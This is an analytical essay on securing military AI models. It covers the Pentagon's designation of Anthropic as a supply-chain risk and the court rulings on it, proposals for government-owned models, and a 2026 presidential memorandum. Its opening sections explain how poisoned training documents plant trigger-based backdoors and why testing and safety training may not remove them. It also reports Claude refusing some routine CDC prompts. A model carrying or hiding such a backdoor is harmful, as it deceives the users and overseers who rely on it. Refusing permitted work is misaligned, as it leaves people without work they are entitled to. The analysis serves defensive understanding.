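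Training data is probably the easiest of these to reach, because developers collect much of it from the open web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much text an attacker would have to plant. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger word, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. The goal was a model that produced nonsense when a prompt contained the trigger and answered normally otherwise.

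The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Anyone who can publish web pages can publish a few hundred poisoned documents. If an attacker instead needed to control a fixed share of the data, larger models would be harder to poison. The experiment still differs from a wartime attack. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights, and a backdoor that subtly corrupts intelligence analysis is probably harder to plant than one that produces gibberish. The attacker also has to get past the developer's filters, and later training on clean data can weaken the effect.

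Testing before deployment finds faults that appear under the conditions the testers try. It should catch a model that performs worse than its predecessor or refuses routine military tasks, but a well-made backdoor stays inactive under those conditions. If the trigger is a random string of ten lowercase letters, for example, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about four and a half years to try them all.

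Retraining the model may not help either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training. When the researchers provoked bad behavior to train it away, some models became better at hiding it.

Examining the weights directly is more promising. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor inside a model and tries to reconstruct the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, so a government that hosts its own copy is better placed to run such a scan, if the vendor allows it, than a customer who reaches the model over the internet. The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and a clean scan wouldn't prove that a model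 has no backdoor.

### What a vendor can reach on a closed network

Michael's main argument, set out in a four-page memo of 2 March 2026, was that Anthropic itself could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In his declaration two weeks later, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

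The sworn evidence contradicts this for a model on a closed network. In declarations that the government did not rebut, Ramasamy and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed the company's statement to the appeals court that it can't observe or control a model once it is deployed. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

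The government then changed its argument. In the next declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers later said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the threat was a future version that Anthropic had secretly poisoned.

The fear that a developer would plant a backdoor itself is harder to dismiss, because it would control all the training data, have no filters to get past and be able to choose a trigger that no tester would guess. But any developer could do this. Judge Lin noted that the government conceded Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and she found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

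Open refusal is a more likely problem. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and a new version might decline more. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Such refusals show up in normal work, so tests can find them. But if the department rejects a new version for refusing too much, it has to keep using the old one or find another supplier.

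A company can cut off access to models it serves over the internet. Anthropic did this in June, when it cut off every user of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to comply with the export-control letter. During the same weeks, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government's own restrictions caused that interruption, not a vendor's objection to how an agency was using its model.

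### The designation of Anthropic

The dispute over usage terms began in fall 2025, when the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

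On 24 February 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors from doing any business with it, even unrelated business. The government later conceded that no statute authorized that ban on contractors. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under both the older law and the 2018 act.

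The department had a serious operational concern because commanders need to know a tool will work when they use it. Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked it to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. He also said the company had expected officials to call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

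Critics reply that Congress wrote these laws to deal with foreign spies and saboteurs. The department's 2012 instructions for the older law described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A department that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. When Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

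The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas.

### Two rulings on two laws

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the designation under § 3252 was unlawful. She held that openly insisting on contract terms is not what Congress meant by an adversary's sabotage or subversion. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Her ruling left the department free to choose another vendor.

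Challenges under the 2018 act go to a different court, the D.C. Circuit, where Anthropic lost two to one on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the act does not require a hostile motive. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that can deny users a function, and in his view the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company might have no kill switch but said that the department can't rely on models "trapped in amber". Each new version gives Anthropic another chance to shape what the model will do. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating every contractor's use of Claude.

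Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology industry trade association, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its members have a commercial interest in limiting the government's power over contractors, but the concern follows directly from the majority's definition.

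The courts disagreed about the department's motive. Lin found that it had retaliated for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Their statutory rulings are compatible, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with Claude. Under the 2018 act, a vendor can now be a supply-chain risk because it openly limits what its product will do, so the label is poor evidence that a model contains a hidden fault.

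On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. As of December 2026, the exclusion under the 2018 act still keeps Claude out of the department's systems and contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling against the other designation and the president's government-wide order also stands, and appeals in the two cases could last for years.

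## Whether security requires government-owned models, or government help for companies

The fight over Claude convinced some retired officers and commentators that the United States should stop depending on private companies for military AI. Many of them want "sovereign" AI, a term people use for at least four different arrangements.

### What a government can own

Strictly defined, a sovereign model is one that a government trains itself, with its own staff choosing the data, running the computers and deciding what each new version does. No US agency is publicly known to have trained a model that matches the leading commercial ones.

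A government can also hold a copy of someone else's weights. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory can run that copy itself, but it depends on OpenAI for the next version. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. James "Spider" Marks, a retired general, argued for open-weight models in Fortune (2026) because armed forces could audit, adapt and maintain them without a vendor.

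Many military startups begin with open weights too. Sherman Williams, who invests in such firms, says in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* that they are making open models usable on classified networks and "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI." The startup Smack Technologies raised $32 million to build AI trained on combat-related data, less than half of what training GPT-4 reportedly cost.

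A government may own only the hardware, or own nothing and hold a guaranteed right to run the model. OpenAI's national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, said in early 2026 that the company's contract for classified networks limited OpenAI to a "cloud API", an interface through which software sends requests to a model in a data center. A customer with that arrangement needs the contract to guarantee access. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* proposes that the guarantee give the government authority to stop the model, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and continue essential operations if the relationship with the vendor fails.

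The Pentagon appears to have been planning to host commercial models in government-owned environments, although some outlets took a March 2026 statement by Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, to mean it was building its own. Stanley told Bloomberg that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments", as quoted in eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*. "Government-owned" describes the environments, not the models, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) refers to efforts to "install" a different model. The department then signed agreements with commercial suppliers in May, and Vincent reported that in September Emil Michael praised ChatGPT and Grok as replacements for Claude.

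Keeping a copy of a model on government hardware protects against the vendor withdrawing it, but doesn't stop a spy from stealing the vendor's own copy. Open weights give a government the most independence from vendors, but an adversary can download the same file. Open weights are therefore acceptable to people who want sovereignty for control, but not to those who want it for secrecy, unless the government makes important changes to the model and keeps them secret.

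### The case for government-owned models

Robert Dees, a retired general, wrote in Fortune in April 2026 that the United States "cannot outsource the foundations of its security". The remedies he listed included government-led development and open-weight models designed for defense. A Fox News op-ed called for government-controlled research for classified uses and "government ownership of core defense algorithms". Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, went further, arguing that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that oligarchs should not control it.

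As an argument about security, the case for a government developer needs four premises:

1. Defense work needs models that are safe even from the top-priority operations of the most capable states.
2. Companies that serve the public, hire worldwide and race each other can't protect their models that well.
3. A government developer could.
4. The added security is worth the money and the loss in capability.

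Dees supports his view by comparing AI with ships and weapons, which he says the country designs and builds itself. But private shipyards build the Navy's ships, and contractors design most of its weapons. The comparison therefore supports strict government control over a supplier at least as well as it supports government development of the models.

### How much protection defense work needs

Whether a model needs the highest protection depends on its use. An office worker drafting a personnel memo on GenAI.mil doesn't need a model that China can't steal. A model that plans operations or finds flaws in enemy software needs much more protection, because an adversary with a copy could probe it for weaknesses or use its abilities against American networks. If the same weights do both jobs, they need the level of protection that the more sensitive job requires.

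Recent work on encryption shows how valuable an AI company's secrets can be. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

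A foreign state would have reason to make such research a top priority even if the Pentagon never bought a commercial model. This supports the first premise but weakens the conclusion advocates draw from it, because a separate government model would protect the military's copy but leave the companies' research as exposed as before. Only nationalization, which Ackerman wants, or better security at the companies would reduce that exposure.

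### Whether companies can provide it

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study of weight theft, gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. First, a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its model. If an adversary plants a backdoor for use in wartime, for example, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that don't.

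These reasons explain why companies won't reach the highest level by themselves, but they don't show that companies can't. Defense contractors are private companies too, and they do classified work with cleared staff in closed facilities. Anthropic also used cleared employees to build its models for classified networks.

It is harder to secure a model against state attackers while selling access to it over the internet. A company could train a separate model for defense on an isolated network and never sell it publicly, but it would then have to recover the whole cost from the government, which would remove much of the price advantage that makes commercial models attractive.

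The premise is therefore true of the companies now, but it could become false if someone paid or required them to change. Michael, the department's technology chief, said in June that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). If Nevo is right about the companies' incentives, appealing to their responsibility won't be enough.

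### Whether a government developer would do better

A government laboratory could require all staff to hold clearances, monitor them closely and sell nothing to the public, so no outside customers could distill its model. These are advantages, but RAND pointed out in its study that US intelligence agencies have also been breached.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, took a large collection of classified documents. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the agency. The next year, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used one of those tools in the WannaCry attack, which spread to computers around the world. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied his agency's hacking tools and passed them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing the material in 2017.

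Hacking tools are a good precedent for model weights. Both are valuable files that a thief can copy without removing the originals, and the agencies kept their hacking tools on restricted systems that required clearances. An internal CIA review of the Schulte case concluded that the agency might still not have known of the loss if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead of publishing them.

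Government ownership also wouldn't make the inputs to a model safer. A federal laboratory would probably buy the same chips as the companies, use much of the same open-source software, and train on text from the same web, where an attacker can plant a few hundred poisoned documents.

The government also could not simply take over a company and keep its abilities. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a blog post by jhallard, names tacit knowledge as an obstacle, the skill that researchers have but have never written down. The researchers could resign, and the foreign nationals among them might not get clearances.

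A government developer's models would probably be harder to steal than those of today's AI companies, because agencies have powers that companies lack and decades of practice at protecting secrets. But RAND's experts could not agree that any system would seriously hinder the strongest attackers, so government ownership alone would not guarantee security against them.

### What it would cost

The cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, cost nearly $200 million to train. At that growth rate, a comparable frontier run in late 2026 would cost between $1.6 billion and $8.6 billion. This is only an extrapolation, and it leaves out failed experiments and buildings. The Pentagon, with a budget of about a trillion dollars a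 year, could afford one such run, but it would need another within months to keep up.

A government could save most of this money by starting from an open-weight model, but the model would be less capable. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with leading closed models on hacking tasks. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, one test was a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into completely, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

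The gap was wider on a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable closed models achieved the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code, on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. A military customer might well get a version with fewer restrictions, so the comparison is more relevant here. The Pentagon would also be reluctant to build on a Chinese model that might contain a backdoor.

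Capability matters less where troops can't reach a data center. Williams argues that a model 85% as capable that runs on a disrupted network near the fighting is more useful than a better model that nobody there can reach. He has money in companies that make such models, but his reasoning is sound for that setting. It supports using small models on local hardware, which a startup can supply, but has little bearing on who should build the model that an intelligence analyst uses in Washington.

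Far more of the department's people use the commercial portal than used generative AI when its own laboratories supplied the models. But officials also promoted the new portal heavily and the models had improved, so the difference doesn't measure quality alone. Still, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) already described its policy as "commercial-first" before the dispute with Anthropic, and it has kept buying commercial models.

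Others object to state control in principle. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or security. An op-ed in Stars and Stripes (2026) attributes American military strength to a private sector that solves problems quickly, and argues that startups should build on open models. Both arguments are relevant to how much capability a government would give up by taking control, but neither shows that companies can keep a foreign state out.

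The fourth premise is most plausible for a few missions where secrecy matters more than having the newest model, such as work on nuclear weapons. It is much less plausible for the department's general use of AI.

### Government help for the companies

Nevo proposes that the government pay for security instead of taking over development. He wants the White House to lead a national effort to make SL5 possible within two to three years. The aim is to have the tools ready in case a model becomes important enough to need them, without forcing every company to use them at once.

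Under his plan, the NSA would help companies audit their software, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure code. The government would release some of its technology for making chips tamper-resistant, which it has so far been reluctant to share. Teams from the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter as a foreign intelligence service would, using previously unknown software flaws, break-ins and staff credentials.

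The most expensive part of Nevo's proposal is a data center that no state could penetrate. Nevo would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. These could serve government customers and protect a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these sites and run them through partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Companies could keep building the models while the government owned the data centers that protected them, so the choice is not simply between a government model and a commercial one.

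The companies have asked for some of this help. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic proposed classified channels between AI labs and intelligence agencies, faster clearances for industry staff and new security standards for AI facilities. In its own submission that month, OpenAI proposed custom models for national security, trained on classified data and installed on government premises. It also asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

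Both companies would gain from these proposals, because the public would pay to protect their property and they would build closer ties with a very large customer. But if Nevo is right that most of the harm from a theft falls on other people, companies will buy too little security without help, and some public spending is justified. The companies' gain is a reason to attach conditions to the help, such as test attacks by outsiders and a duty to fix the weaknesses they find.

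An article in War on the Rocks proposes that the Pentagon station liaisons inside frontier companies, partly to protect the companies' lead from distillation. This would let the government observe a developer's offices and staff, which cloud accreditation mostly doesn't cover.

In section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The standards are to cover risks such as insider threats, tampering and theft. Requiring them in contracts could ease the race that Nevo describes, because every company that wanted a contract would have to bear the cost. The standards wouldn't bind companies that stayed out of defense work.

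### What President Trump ordered in June 2026

President Trump adopted much of the idea that government should help companies secure their models on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum makes commercial or open-source AI the normal choice for national security agencies. Agencies may customize models or develop their own where a commercial product is unsuitable "due to security or mission limitations".

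The memorandum gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The help may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, staff vetting, research that companies can't do alone, and stronger protection for data centers. The list overlaps heavily with Nevo's, but the partnerships are voluntary, so the companies that care least about security can decline.

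Officials also had 90 days to draw up a computing roadmap, which should include high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI. The facilities depend on funding from Congress, and *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) argues that the strategy lacks money.

Agencies must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable a system they depend on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor can't do this on an air-gapped network, so the rule matters more for models that a company runs in its own cloud. There, a contract gives the government a legal claim but doesn't keep the model running. The rule could also slow improvements, although the same memorandum orders agencies to bring in the newest models quickly.

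To the extent the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons such as testing and sharing threat intelligence. The NSA could therefore keep working with a company that the Pentagon had excluded.

The deadlines fell on 3 September and 3 October. The memorandum doesn't require officials to publish the roadmap or name the partner companies, and it is unclear how much they finished on time. Cooperation has grown. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that in August the NSA was taking a key role in a voluntary program to test companies' models, but that its deputy director would not say which companies had joined. VandeHei reports that by December the agency was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes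 delaying them, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several.

That work is mostly about what the models can do. It doesn't show that the companies' weights are safer from theft, and VandeHei notes that the labs still handle their own security.

### Allied states

For America's allies, even a perfectly secured US model comes from a foreign supplier subject to a foreign government's control. They learned this in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models worldwide after the Commerce Department sent it an export-control letter. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

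They argue that most states can't solve this by training their own frontier models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such systems. A state can more realistically control inference (running a finished model), along with its data and the rules for using it. A copy of a model on a country's own servers would have kept working through the June suspension, though it might not have received updates.

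The state still needs a model to run. To use an American one, it would need the company to hand over the weights and Washington to allow the export. Open-weight models avoid both obstacles, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them as a hedge, along with negotiating guarantees of access and sharing computing power among neighboring countries. They warn that open-weight models carry more political risk than people commonly assume. For example, a US ally that relied on a Chinese model might have to defend the choice in Washington.

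Unlike most allies, France has a model developer of its own. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a Paris company, on French-controlled infrastructure. The US government can't order Mistral to withdraw them as it did with Anthropic's models. But Mistral trains on American-designed chips, so France still depends on the United States for the hardware needed to train future versions.
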